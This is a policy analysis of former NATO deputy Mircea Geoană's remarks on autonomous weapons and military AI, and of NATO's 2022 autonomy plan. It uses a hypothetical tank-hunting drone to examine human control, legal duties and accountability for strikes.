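# Mircea Geoană on military autonomy, human control and the ethics of AI weapons

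## Who is Mircea Geoană, and what does human control of a weapon mean?

Mircea Geoană is a Romanian diplomat and politician who was Deputy Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of European and North American countries, from October 2019 to 10 September 2024. According to NATO's biography of him, *Mircea Geoană*, he had been ambassador to the United States, foreign minister and president of the Romanian Senate, and was the first deputy from a country that joined the Alliance after the Cold War. He chaired NATO's Innovation Board while the Alliance wrote its first policies on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, so his view of autonomous weapons is worth knowing. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, thanked him for his "focus on technology and emerging security challenges" in a notice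 that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. After leaving NATO, Geoană ran for President of Romania and finished sixth. He still heads the Aspen Institute Romania, a policy forum that he founded. He spoke as its president around the Bucharest Forum of November 2026, and *Bucharest Forum 2026* (Coman, 2026) quotes him on what the defence of the Black Sea means for energy supplies, trade and investment.

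### What the office can do

A Deputy Secretary General has a good deal of visibility but very little power over weapons. Even the Secretary General mostly chairs and persuades. NATO describes that job as speaking for the organisation, running its International Staff and chairing the North Atlantic Council, the Alliance's main political decision-making body. The deputy chairs the Council when the Secretary General is away, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*. The deputy also chairs the High-Level Task Force, where members consult on conventional arms control (NATO, 2025).

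The chair of a NATO meeting has no casting vote, because NATO does not vote. At every level, from the Council to the smallest committee, members talk until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, and NATO acknowledges that they sometimes "agree to disagree". The 1949 treaty mostly does not specify how members should make decisions. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) treats the consensus rule as a set of practices that developed without a voting procedure. Some US senators proposed abandoning the rule in 2003, after the Allies disagreed over Iraq, but they were unsuccessful.

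Any one government can block a NATO text, so anything the alliance adopts on military AI must be acceptable to both its most cautious and its most permissive members. The members own the armed drones, and each government stays in charge of its own forces after a text is adopted. Under the Council's rules, every country "retains complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions". In a joint operation, the Council approves common rules for the use of force, but a government can hold its own troops to tighter ones. Outside NATO operations, each government sets its own rules.

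The United States shows how much happens at the national level. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a December 2026 memo set deadlines for the new command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) suggests that Congress has been at work as well, and a NATO deputy has no say in either the command or the rules.

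In *Remarks by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană*, delivered to business students in June 2021, Geoană (2021) said that Stoltenberg had asked him to be the Alliance's champion of innovation. He said NATO's role was to spread a culture of innovation, keep members' equipment working together and set standards, and that it was not "in the business of replicating what nations do". The Innovation Board brought together senior civilian and military leaders from across NATO. On 24 October 2022, Geoană chaired a session where these leaders met twelve outside experts whom the Alliance had appointed to advise it on new technologies (NATO, 2022). The Aspen Security Forum's *Mircea Geoană* also credits him with a part in creating DIANA, an accelerator for defence start-ups, and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in them. This work can influence which technologies reach an army, but it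 doesn't settle when a weapon may fire.

The same caution applies to his speeches. The International Staff drafts policy papers and speeches for the organisation, according to NATO's *International Staff*, and a deputy who departed from agreed policy on a subject this sensitive would soon face objections from thirty member governments. When Geoană said "we" in a NATO speech, he was usually reporting what governments had already accepted. His unscripted answers to questions are more likely to contain his own views, though he was still speaking as an official.

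### A drone looking for tanks

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a square of farmland, ten kilometres on each side, for armoured vehicles. The drone carries a camera, several small missiles and image-recognition software trained on pictures of tanks and troop carriers. As it flies back and forth over the square, the software scores each vehicle in view on how closely it resembles a tank. If the score passes a threshold, the drone marks that vehicle as a target. What has to happen before the drone fires a missile at it?

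CEPA, a Washington research institute, uses the common three-way scale, in which a human is in the loop, on the loop or off the loop (many writers prefer "out of the loop").

With a person in the loop, the drone sends its picture to an operator and fires a missile only if the operator approves. Every strike therefore needs a working radio link, and an enemy who jams the link prevents the drone from firing. This vulnerability is a large part of the military case for removing the operator from the loop.

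With a person on the loop, the drone alerts the operator that it will fire in, say, twenty seconds, and fires unless the operator stops it. An army can then have each operator supervise many more drones than under the first arrangement, but the veto becomes less effective as the number grows. If one operator watches twenty drones and each marks three vehicles an hour, an alert arrives every minute on average, and some will overlap. If the link fails, the drone can hold its fire, which leaves the operator without a weapon, or it can carry on. If it carries on, then whatever its official classification, the person is out of the loop because the operator can no longer stop it.

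When humans are out of the loop, the drone marks targets and fires by itself. Under CEPA's definition, humans then "have no control", which seems too strong. Somebody still chose the square of farmland, the hour, the type of target, the threshold and the number of missiles, but nobody has any influence after launch.

By the definition above, the drone is an autonomous weapon if it can fire without approval, so the on-the-loop version qualifies. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that "no one can agree" on what "autonomous weapon" means, and in many public arguments about "killer robots" the two sides are picturing different versions of the drone.

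An invented example illustrates why the choice matters. The square holds 10 armoured vehicles and 200 tractors, lorries and buses. The software recognises 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the others for armour. On average, it marks 9 real targets and 4 civilian vehicles, so about three marks in ten are wrong. If eight of the armoured vehicles leave during the afternoon, the software's error rates stay the same, but it marks roughly 2 real targets and still marks 4 civilian vehicles, so about two marks in three are wrong.

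The code was the same, but a mark meant something different in the new place. A test on a firing range is therefore of little use in predicting how a weapon will behave over a farming district, and the size of the search area and the length of the flight matter as much as the quality of the software. An operator in the loop at least has a chance to catch the four mistakes, but won't always do so. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a returning British jet for an incoming missile, its crew fired, and both airmen died.

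### Three duties in law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions states the rules most fully, and countries that never ratified it, including the United States, accept its core rules as binding custom. Three duties are relevant to the drone.

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian property from military targets, and to attack only what is military. Telling a tractor from a tank is the obvious test, and better software would help with it. In other cases, recognising a vehicle's shape is not enough. An armoured ambulance has the outline of a troop carrier. A tank crew may be standing beside its vehicle with raised hands, and software that looks for the shape of a tank would correctly give that tank a high score but miss the crew's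 surrender.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a tank beside a village clinic is shelling a town, a commander might lawfully accept some risk to the clinic. If the tank has broken down and is waiting for a tow, the commander probably could not. The picture from the drone could be identical in both cases. A score for "tank" doesn't measure the advantage of destroying this one today, which depends on the rest of the battle. Engineers can add a crude rule, such as no strikes within 200 metres of a building, and it may well prevent harm, but a person has then made the proportionality judgment in advance, for every village at once.

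Taking precautions means checking the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if something turns out to be wrong. Suppose the commander learns, twenty minutes after launch, that buses full of evacuees are about to cross the square. She can tell an operator in the loop to refuse every strike, or an operator on the loop to bring the drone home. If the drone is out of the loop and has no link, she can only wait for its fuel to run out, and whether she took proper precautions depends on how short a flight she allowed.

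All three duties depend on what counts as "the attack", and lawyers disagree about that. If the attack is the launch, a commander can weigh the risks once, for the whole square and the whole afternoon. If each missile is a separate attack, somebody has to weigh the risks again each time, and nobody is in a position to do so when humans are out of the loop. The first reading is easy enough to defend when the square is small and empty, but it gets harder to defend as the square grows and the hours pass, because the commander knows less about what she is attacking.

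### Control and judgment

Two phrases compete to describe what people owe in this situation, and they sound more alike than they are.

Human control is a person's ability to understand, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. Advocates of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", as the International Committee of the Red Cross did in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during a week of talks in Geneva. Diplomats at those talks could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Under this standard, control of the drone depends on whether the commander knows what the software tends to get wrong over farmland, whether she has confined the drone to a place and time she can answer for, and whether anyone can call it back.

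Human judgment is a looser standard, and the United States prefers it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that standard, people decide how and when to use force but need not approve each strike. A commander who studied the test results, judged the square to be clear of civilians and launched the drone for an hour has exercised judgment, even if nobody could stop it afterwards.

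The case for the looser standard is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. An operator who has five seconds to assess a blurred image, and who has approved the last forty targets without incident, is in the loop but exercises almost no judgment. A commander who spent a morning on the launch decision has thought harder about the use of force. For decades, militaries have also used weapons that find their own targets after firing, such as homing torpedoes, and few people regard all of them as out of control.

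However, judgment can only cover what somebody knew at the time. The commander thought carefully that morning but could not consider the evacuees, because they had not yet set out. Each government also decides for itself what "appropriate" means, and a government under pressure in a war will interpret it loosely.

Neither phrase matches the loop categories exactly. The tired operator with five seconds to decide may fail a test of meaningful control even though he approves every strike. A drone that nobody can recall might come close to passing if it flies for ten minutes over open sea where only warships sail. An official who promises that humans will stay "in control" or "responsible" could therefore mean any of the three versions of the drone, so one has to ask which version the official means.

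### Who answers for a mistake

If the drone destroys a bus, accountability requires that an identifiable person or state answer for it. Autonomy makes this difficult, and better software would make the problem rarer but would not eliminate it.

If an operator approved the strike, an investigator can start by asking what he saw and how long he had to decide. This risks being unfair, since the operator may be blamed for a bad camera and an impossible workload. If there was no operator, the investigator has to work backwards. The commander launched a weapon that her army had approved. The officials who approved it relied on tests. The engineers met the specification they were given, perhaps years earlier, and had never heard of this valley. All of them contributed to the passengers' deaths, and each can honestly point to someone else.

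Criminal law is poorly suited to this because it usually requires proof of a guilty mind. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must generally show intent and knowledge, and nobody intended to hit a bus. Commanders can be held responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but that doctrine doesn't apply here because software cannot commit crimes. However, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who had read that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in fifty for armour, and still sent it over two hundred of them, might therefore have a case to answer.

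A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes rely on this point, and they correctly add that ordinary shells also go astray without anyone standing trial. But a state pays from its treasury, often years later and often without admitting fault, which gives the next commander little reason to hesitate before launching.

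## What has Geoană said about autonomous weapons and responsibility for force?

While he was at NATO, Geoană often spoke about artificial intelligence but hardly ever mentioned autonomous weapons. His clearest reference to them, and apparently the only one by name, came on 19 May 2021 at Defence Disrupted, a conference for technology start-ups interested in defence. According to NATO's transcript (NATO, 2021), he said that many citizens, mainly young ones, were looking "with concern" at autonomous weapon systems and at some uses of AI and big data that might seem to deviate from "our moral compass".

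He did not say whether he shared the concern. He advised the start-ups to talk with NATO about ethics early, since a company that makes something for civilians may never think about how an army could use or abuse it. That is sensible, but it treats the weapons as a problem of public confidence. He did not address the separate question of whether a machine should pick its own targets.

He used the broader phrase "autonomous systems" more freely. NATO applies it to unarmed machines as well as weapons, so it doesn't necessarily refer to weapons when he uses it. At a security forum in Sofia in October 2020, Geoană said NATO's scientists were working on autonomous systems such as minesweeping vessels. Shortly afterwards he listed autonomous systems, along with hypersonic missiles and cyber warfare, among the technologies that Russia and China were developing. Both statements may well be true,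 but he illustrated NATO's work with a minesweeper and presented its rivals' work as a threat. A minesweeper raises few of the questions that the drone over farmland raises, because its targets have no people in them.

Geoană came closer to discussing autonomous weapons on 13 July 2021, when he said that NATO's approach to autonomous systems would include its work with the United Nations. He was speaking at a summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up. He presumably had the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons in mind, though he did not mention them. NATO is not a party to the treaty under which those talks take place, and its members negotiate for themselves.

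### Law and accountability

Geoană's statements on responsibility were general at first and mostly remained so. In *Speech by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană on NATO and innovation*, Geoană (2020) told an online forum called HumanAIze on 28 September that NATO was ready to discuss the "hard ethical questions" about new technologies and was strongly committed to international humanitarian law. He did not list those questions. The only ethical problem he described in any detail was bias. He said that AI tools can deepen inequality between women and men, and that a NATO office was studying how.

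The commitment to humanitarian law is a limited concession, because that law already binds every NATO member, whatever weapons it uses. The dispute is over what the law requires when nobody reviews each strike. Geoană went a little further when he called for international norms on new technologies, provided they did not stifle innovation, and said that "we cannot allow anything and everything to happen in this space".

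The following spring, he took a similar message to the European Parliament's special committee on AI. In *Opening remarks by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană*, delivered on 4 March, Geoană (2021) asked for a common framework for the responsible use of AI, based on democratic values and the rule of law. He argued that AI would be effective only if Allies trusted one another and the public trusted them. His examples came from intelligence work, where software finds the relevant data and leaves analysts more time to interpret it. This work is not itself a use of force, but analysts' conclusions can be used to select targets.

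Geoană came closest to answering the question of responsibility in a speech to a Bulgarian conference on AI and cyber security on 27 September 2021. NATO's summary, *Deputy Secretary General* (2021), reports that he put accountability and governability at the core of the coming AI strategy and said later strategies, including the one on autonomy, would follow the same approach. Governability means, roughly, that people can tell when a system is not behaving as intended and switch it off.

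Geoană promised that somebody would answer for an autonomous system and that somebody could shut it down, but he did not promise that anybody could stop an attack. An army might be able to ground all its drones after a bad strike without having had any way to prevent that strike. He also did not say who would answer for a destroyed bus.

Geoană does not say in any of these speeches that a person must approve an attack or be able to stop one, and no such statement has turned up in his interviews in English or Romanian. He may have made one elsewhere, since he speaks five languages and addressed many audiences. He did not argue for letting machines fire freely either.

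Geoană had at least one good chance to discuss military AI. In Sofia, the moderator relayed a question about whether NATO would take a common position on 5G networks or on AI-based military capabilities. Geoană replied that NATO was "not a rule enforcer, but a standard setter", that governments and parliaments decide for themselves, and that NATO had tightened its requirements for secure communications. He addressed only the 5G part of the question. He represented thirty governments and had no agreed text to cite, so he probably had nothing to say about AI on their behalf, and his silence is weak evidence of his personal views.

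That excuse was weaker by November 2023, when NATO had had an autonomy plan for a year. On 27 November, Geoană addressed a conference in Brussels on responsible innovation in defence. NATO (2023) reported his view that new technologies bring risks, including to security, and that the Alliance was innovating "cooperatively, differently and, most of all, responsibly". Its short account doesn't mention weapons, human control or the plan, though he may have said more in the speech.

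### The Chicago claim

One remark doesn't fit this pattern. In an online session with business students at the University of Chicago on 21 June 2021, Geoană answered a question by praising NATO's "recent AI strategy" and saying that the Alliance had decided "the way in which AI is used or not used in combat".

Thirty governments had not agreed on what AI may do in battle, although this statement, taken at face value, would mean that they had. Such an agreement would have made it his most important statement on the subject. NATO did not yet have an AI strategy. In May he had told the start-ups that the Alliance was still working on one, and on 13 July, 22 days after Chicago, he said that NATO was "currently finalising" it. NATO still described its adoption as "upcoming" in late September, and the Allies adopted the strategy in October.

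He may have made an honest mistake. In February 2021 defence ministers had agreed a broader strategy for putting NATO's plans on new technologies into effect, as he told the European Parliament a few weeks later, and he may have confused the two documents. Or the draft principles on AI may have been far enough along that he considered them settled, although under the consensus rule a draft becomes a decision only when every government accepts it. He was also speaking unscripted and trying to cover quantum computing, biotechnology and space in the same answer.

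Geoană's answer to a question later in the session is a larger problem than the timing. A student who worked for a large Chinese AI company said that her employer refused all military work, and asked what threat NATO saw from Chinese AI. Geoană answered that, in its AI strategy, NATO was "not speaking about the military use per se of AI" but about ethical use that respects international law, so that states and other groups would have a clear rule against abuse.

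That is a much smaller claim than the first, and it better describes what NATO adopted in October, a set of general principles that doesn't list what AI may and may not do in combat. Anyone who quotes the Chicago remark as proof that NATO has settled when a weapon may fire is therefore wrong about what NATO adopted as well as the date.

### Why he thought NATO could be both fast and careful

Geoană made much the same case to most of these audiences, though never all of it in one place. It begins with NATO's rivals, Russia and China, which he told the European Parliament were adopting AI "at pace, with little regard for human rights and data privacy". In 2020 he had warned of a new "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that made Americans fear they had fallen behind. He estimated that private companies now produce 90 per cent of the technologies that armies share with civilians,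 so what matters is how quickly an army can adopt them. In Chicago he called this "a race for adoption", and in July he said NATO had to move "fast and even faster".

Geoană argued that ethics helps NATO move faster on AI, because armed forces cannot make good use of it if their own public distrusts it or if Allies will not share data with one another. He therefore wanted NATO to be open about its principles, especially for military uses that parts of the public find sensitive.

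Geoană also sees the contest with NATO's opponents as one about ethics. He told the start-ups in May that democratic values and ethical norms were NATO's "number one strategic difference with our opponents". Văcărescu's *Geoană* reports an interview he gave while in office, in which he called the balance between technological progress and ethics the "defining struggle of our era". He lived almost half his life under communism in Romania and mentioned it repeatedly in speeches, so there is no reason to think he meant this only as public relations.

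NATO cannot regulate as the European Union does, but Geoană said that its defence standards become the "gold standard" almost automatically. In Sofia he described a defence minister from sub-Saharan Africa who announced at NATO headquarters that his country, which had no connection to NATO, had already adopted its military standards because they were the best in the world. At a cyber security forum on 18 March 2021, NATO (2021) reported, he said that the Alliance should make sure that global rules are shaped by its values and not by those of "those who seek to undermine them". On this view, speed and ethics support each other, because the armies that master a technology first have the best chance of writing the rules for it.

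The argument is coherent, and the part about public trust seems right. The part about rivals is weaker when applied to weapons. His examples of abuse were China's use of facial recognition to control its own citizens and hostile cyber activity against hospitals during the pandemic. Governments that do such things may well be careless with autonomous weapons too. But his argument depends on Russian or Chinese weapons operating under less human control than NATO's, and he offered no evidence that they did.

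The story about the African minister also supports Geoană's argument less than he wanted. Armies have good reason to copy NATO's procedures and equipment standards, because adopting them makes an army more capable. A rule that an operator must approve each strike can put an army at a disadvantage, at least when the radio link fails, and an enemy has no obvious reason to copy it. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, shared the July panel with Geoană and said that standards "mean very little if they're not operationalised or implemented".

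### Does the race undo the restraint?

Suppose two armies start out requiring an operator to approve every strike. One learns to jam the other's radio links, and the drones waiting for approval start returning without firing their missiles. The jammed army reprograms its drones to fire unless the operator objects, and a few months later it lets them fire even when the link is dead. Its rival notices and does the same. Neither government intended to remove the operator, and each can say with some justification that the other left it little choice.

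This is the main objection to Geoană's position, and his view of Russia and China strengthens it, because a government that expects no restraint from its enemy will not wait long for proof before loosening its own rules. Rushing is risky even without an arms race in the strict sense, since the easiest way to field a weapon sooner is to test it in fewer places.

Diplomats have raised the general worry without directing it at Geoană. dig.watch's *Pre 10* summarises a session in which Austria's ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter compared the present to an "Oppenheimer moment" and called for decisive action to prevent an unregulated arms race in autonomous weapons. On Geoană's July panel, by contrast, Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador in Washington, advised the West to "stop whining and run faster", although he also wanted governments to turn their values into concrete laws before the technology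 got out of control.

Geoană's remarks suggest that adopting military technology faster need not weaken human control. He described a race over how quickly armies buy technology and learn to use it, and most of that technology is civilian in origin. A defence ministry that takes five years to buy image-recognition software could buy it in one without taking any operator out of the loop. His main example for the European Parliament was software that gives analysts more time to think, which would leave people more room for judgment.

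He also said that competition needs limits. A student in Chicago asked whether NATO's language about China meant more competition at a time when the world needed cooperation. Geoană answered that a global power is obliged to play by the rules, "including in arms control", and to be more open about how it intends to use its forces. He said NATO had no interest in a new Cold War and that competition ought to encourage countries to collaborate. He had earlier quoted with approval, to the European Parliament, a new American strategy paper on the need for guardrails against misuse and for ways to manage the risk that competition leads to conflict. He therefore saw the danger of a race that neither side wants, and favoured the usual remedy of rules that apply to both.

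The reply works for most of what NATO buys, but not for the jammed drone, where the operator causes the delay and the army gains its advantage by removing him. An official facing that choice needs to know whether to give up speed or control, and can't work that out from "responsible use". In these speeches Geoană never said that NATO should accept a military disadvantage to keep a person in control. He wanted China to accept arms control, but named no limit on autonomous weapons that NATO's own members should accept.

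### Since leaving NATO

Geoană no longer has to speak for the Alliance, and his public remarks on defence technology have become blunter and shifted from ethics towards supply. *Europe Must Step Up* (Biggs, 2025) summarises a conversation at a defence technology event in which Geoană discussed the role of private companies in defence. He said that the United States could not sustain a military strategy on three fronts by itself, and that Europe would have to reassess what it could do for itself.

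On 29 May 2026, a Russian drone carrying explosives crashed into a block of flats in Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube close to Ukraine, and injured two people. In a Facebook post that day, Geoană blamed inadequate sensors and interceptors, delays in learning from four years of war in Ukraine, and a procurement system that could not keep up with changes in warfare, according to *Geoana* (Matei and Iacob, 2026), a report for the Romanian news agency.

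Romania had sent up two F-16 fighters, but a Romanian general said they had only four minutes to shoot the drone down, according to *‘Much better defence’ required to avert Russian drones* (Mc Mahon and Skujins, 2026). Three days after the crash, Geoană questioned whether a fighter or an expensive missile was the right tool. In the Euronews broadcast interview of the same title (2026), he recommended acoustic sensors and cheaper anti-drone systems, which he said were already on the market. He added that governments have to buy and adapt much faster because jamming methods change every few months.

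None of this addresses human control, which is understandable when a drone has just hit a block of flats. But the question is especially hard to avoid in defence against cheap drones. A fighter pilot has very little time to find a small, low-flying target in four minutes, though someone on the ground could easily approve a single shot. If fifty drones arrived together, one operator would have less than five seconds for each in those four minutes.

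The case for letting the machine fire is stronger here than over farmland, because the intended targets have no crew. But people could still be hurt, since rescue helicopters and light aircraft also fly low, and debris from an interception falls on whoever is underneath. Geoană's call for faster procurement does not settle who should authorise the shot.

Geoană gave an interview to the newspaper Cotidianul at the NATO summit in Ankara in July. Crangasu (2026), in *EXCLUSIV Mircea Geoană, pentru Cotidianul, despre NATO 3.0, întâlnirea Trump-Zelenski*, quotes him as saying that Romania, after neglecting its defence industry for decades, must not miss a military and technological "industrial revolution". He also said that Europe could not fully replace the United States in its defence because this would cost too much and take too long, and because Europe lacked the technology. If he is right,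 European armies will keep relying on American systems for years, and American engineers will have built many of them to the Pentagon's standard of human judgment, even if Europeans set tighter rules for using them.

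## What did NATO's 2022 autonomy plan commit the Alliance to?

In October 2022 NATO's members committed to using autonomous systems lawfully and responsibly, and to making these systems work together. They did not publicly promise that a person would approve each strike, but NATO has published only a summary of about 700 words, and the full Autonomy Implementation Plan may contain more.

### From a roadmap to a plan

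In 2019 the Allies approved a roadmap for seven technologies, which *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists as AI, autonomy, biotechnology, data, hypersonics, quantum technology and space. Defence ministers agreed NATO's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, and the officials who later wrote about autonomy borrowed that strategy's ethical principles.

In September 2022, David van Weel, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, described the draft autonomy plan to reporters shortly before governments were due to negotiate it, according to Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* (2022). He promised "common standards that we expect all the allies to adhere to". He also said NATO wanted to publish as much as it could, because secrecy would not earn the public's trust. Defence ministers approved the plan on 13 October. NATO mentioned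 it in half a sentence of a news item that was mostly about a new review board for AI.

Geoană's documented role in the plan is small. He chaired the Innovation Board during these years and correctly predicted in 2021 that the autonomy work would follow the approach of the AI strategy. He may have influenced the plan in meetings, but no public account seems to credit him with writing or negotiating it.

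### Seven outcomes and no deadlines

The core of the summary is a list of seven outcomes, which NATO describes as future conditions. Allies will share an understanding of what autonomous systems are. They will be able to deploy linked groups of machines from different countries and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". They will have common standards and doctrine, hold regular exercises that help bring autonomous systems into operations at scale, and defend those systems against new threats. They will have clear routes for fielding AI-enabled systems in line with NATO's principles and international law. The public will trust the Alliance to use autonomous systems responsibly.

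The published text sets no deadline for any of these commitments. The list's closest reference to human control is managing "different levels of autonomy", which implies that Allies will use several levels. NATO doesn't specify which of them is acceptable in a weapon.

CEPA reports that NATO defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach its goals within set parameters, following an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". A drone that searches farmland for armoured vehicles could meet that definition even if an operator approves every missile, because it can choose its own route.

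Weapons get one paragraph of the summary. NATO's climate policy gets a heading of its own, "Green autonomy".

The last part of the plan commits Allies to protect their systems from interference and deception (a drone might mistake plywood tanks for real ones, for example), protect their forces and populations from harmful uses of autonomy, and keep the technology out of rivals' hands. NATO also warns that rivals may use disinformation to make the public distrust military autonomy, and says Allies will try to counter such disinformation.

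That threat is plausible, but NATO doesn't explain how it would tell a hostile campaign from an honest objection. A Russian troll account and a sincere opponent of autonomous weapons could post the same sentence. Because public trust is one of the seven outcomes, officials may be tempted to treat doubt as a communications problem, even when the doubters have asked a fair question about who approves a strike.

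### Human responsibility by reference

The summary never uses the phrases "human control" or "human judgment", and the word "human" appears in it only as part of "humanitarian". The plan addresses human responsibility by adopting two older texts: NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for AI, and eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in 2019.

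In the AI strategy, NATO and its members committed to developing and using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and added that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". This is similar to the Pentagon's standard of human judgment "over the use of force", but looser. NATO's principle covers every military use of AI, from administration to weapons, so it does not specify whether anyone must exercise judgment over a strike itself.

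Under the governability principle, AI must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction". People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as "disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour.

The CCW principles are more specific about weapons. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reprints all eleven. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must operate new weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Interaction between people and the weapon should ensure that its use is lawful, but this interaction "may take various forms" and happen at various stages of the weapon's life. An operator approving a strike is one form, and an engineer setting the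 drone's threshold two years earlier could be another.

NATO undertook to align with these principles, but its summary describes only two of them: that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. Richard Moyes criticised both in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons. He wrote that the first "adds nothing", since no state had argued otherwise, and that the second ended the text on "a flat note of insecurity". He was more favourable about the principles on responsibility and human-machine interaction, which NATO did not describe, though he regarded the latter as a placeholder for more substantial work.

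Most states at the 2019 talks preferred "human control", according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, but the American delegation insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from the final report. Brazil and Costa Rica objected. NATO's 2022 plan also needed American consent, which probably explains why it omits the phrase, although the plan's negotiating record is not public and another government may have objected as well.

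Individual members can go further than the autonomy plan. Britain's AI principles, published a few months before it, require "human control" throughout a system's life (Liivoja, 2025, *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*). The plan is loose enough for both Britain and the United States to keep their own wording.

### What the principles ask of the drone

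The drone's image-recognition software is AI, so all six of NATO's principles apply to it. They wouldn't necessarily apply to an older weapon that uses fixed rules to home in on a radar signal, although the CCW principles would still be relevant.

| Principle | What an army must do with the drone | What its government still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obey national and international law | Whether "the attack" is the launch or each missile |
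| Responsibility and accountability | Use judgment and care, and make people clearly responsible | Which people, and how much judgment |
| Explainability and traceability | Make the scoring clear enough for others to review | How much an operator must understand |
| Reliability | Define the drone's job and test it for that job | How narrow the job is, and how many errors are too many |
| Governability | Be able to notice unintended behaviour and shut the drone down | Who can do so, and whether it must work without a radio link |
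| Bias mitigation | Look for skewed training pictures | Which errors matter enough to fix |

The reliability principle could do the most good. If an army defines the job as "finding armoured vehicles over farmland", the drone may pass its tests and still cause harm on an afternoon when most of the tanks have left. A definition that also limited the length of the flight and required recent evidence of tanks in the area would prevent much of that harm. Both definitions meet the principle's requirement to be "explicit" and "well-defined".

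Neither clause of NATO's governability principle clearly requires a working radio link to a drone. In the case of the evacuees' buses, which the commander learns about after launch, the drone is doing exactly what its designers intended, so the duty to be able to switch off a misbehaving system does not obviously apply. The clause about avoiding unintended consequences might cover the buses, and the duty of precaution in humanitarian law certainly does. But an army could argue that a drone that shuts itself down when it detects a fault is governable enough.

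Even so, governability goes beyond the law of war. Liivoja points out that no specific rule corresponds to it, and that it also covers unintended consequences that break no law. If an army loses control of a drone and it circles a village for an hour without firing, the army may have broken no law, but it has fallen short of what NATO agreed.

Under the accountability principle, the army should already have made clear who is responsible if the drone destroys a bus. NATO does not say whether that is the commander, the official who approved the weapon or somebody else. Moyes describes a worse possibility, in which an institution authorises a weapon with too much freedom of action and then holds a commander accountable for results that cannot reasonably be considered her responsibility. Naming the commander in advance would satisfy the wording of NATO's principle but would not make the arrangement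 fair.

None of these public texts forbids a strike that no person approved. An out-of-the-loop drone could comply with all of them if government lawyers had reviewed it, engineers had tested it for a defined job, and a commander within a proper chain of command had launched it after careful thought. But the texts do not generally authorize its use either. Humanitarian law could still rule out a particular launch, such as one over a crowded road, and any government can forbid its own forces to use such a drone at all, so a commander would have to ask her own ministry whether she may launch it.

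### Vague, voluntary and partly secret

Liivoja finds that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" "raise as many questions as they answer". None of the seven sets of principles he compares, NATO's included, defines accountability or responsibility. He also offers the best defence of this vagueness, that a more precise statement might not hold for every AI system. The human involvement the law requires depends on the machine and where an army uses it, so a rule that suits a missile defence battery at sea may be reckless for a drone over farmland.

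That is a good reason to keep the general principles broad, but it doesn't explain why NATO has no more detailed public rule for weapons that select their own targets, a much narrower class than "AI".

Enforcement is even weaker. Simona Soare, a lecturer at Lancaster University, told Defence and Security Systems International that the principles are voluntary, with "no mechanism to ensure their enforceability", and that there is "no formula" for putting a principle such as explainability into practice. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, replied that members would close the gap by reviewing one another's work and using a practical toolkit. He said the principles were like "seatbelts not like brakes", and called the choice between principles and military advantage a "false dilemma".

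Soare also expects soldiers to reject AI that they can't trust, and she is probably right. Their self-interest will do a lot to prevent a drone from attacking its own side, but less to protect civilians in another country, because the soldiers themselves aren't at risk there.

NATO has good reasons for secrecy. Test results would show an enemy how to fool the drone, and even knowing that a person must approve every strike would help an enemy with a jammer. But the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and van Weel himself argued that openness was necessary for trust.

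Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, grants that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together, but asks whose rules apply when two countries share a system and set different thresholds for lethal action. Suppose one country's drone finds a tank and another country's launcher fires the missile. The first country requires a person's approval, while the second requires only that a person have a chance to object. The plan encourages this kind of linked system, but there is no public answer to whose rules would apply. Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form before joining a shared system, which sounds practical, though governments may be reluctant to be so explicit.

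### What the review board has produced

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member country nominates one expert, is supposed to turn the principles into practice. In the board's founding summary, NATO (2022) tasked it with producing toolkits and a certification standard and helping members share good practice. The certification was to be a "process standard", which looks at how a team builds and checks a system but doesn't guarantee how well the system performs.

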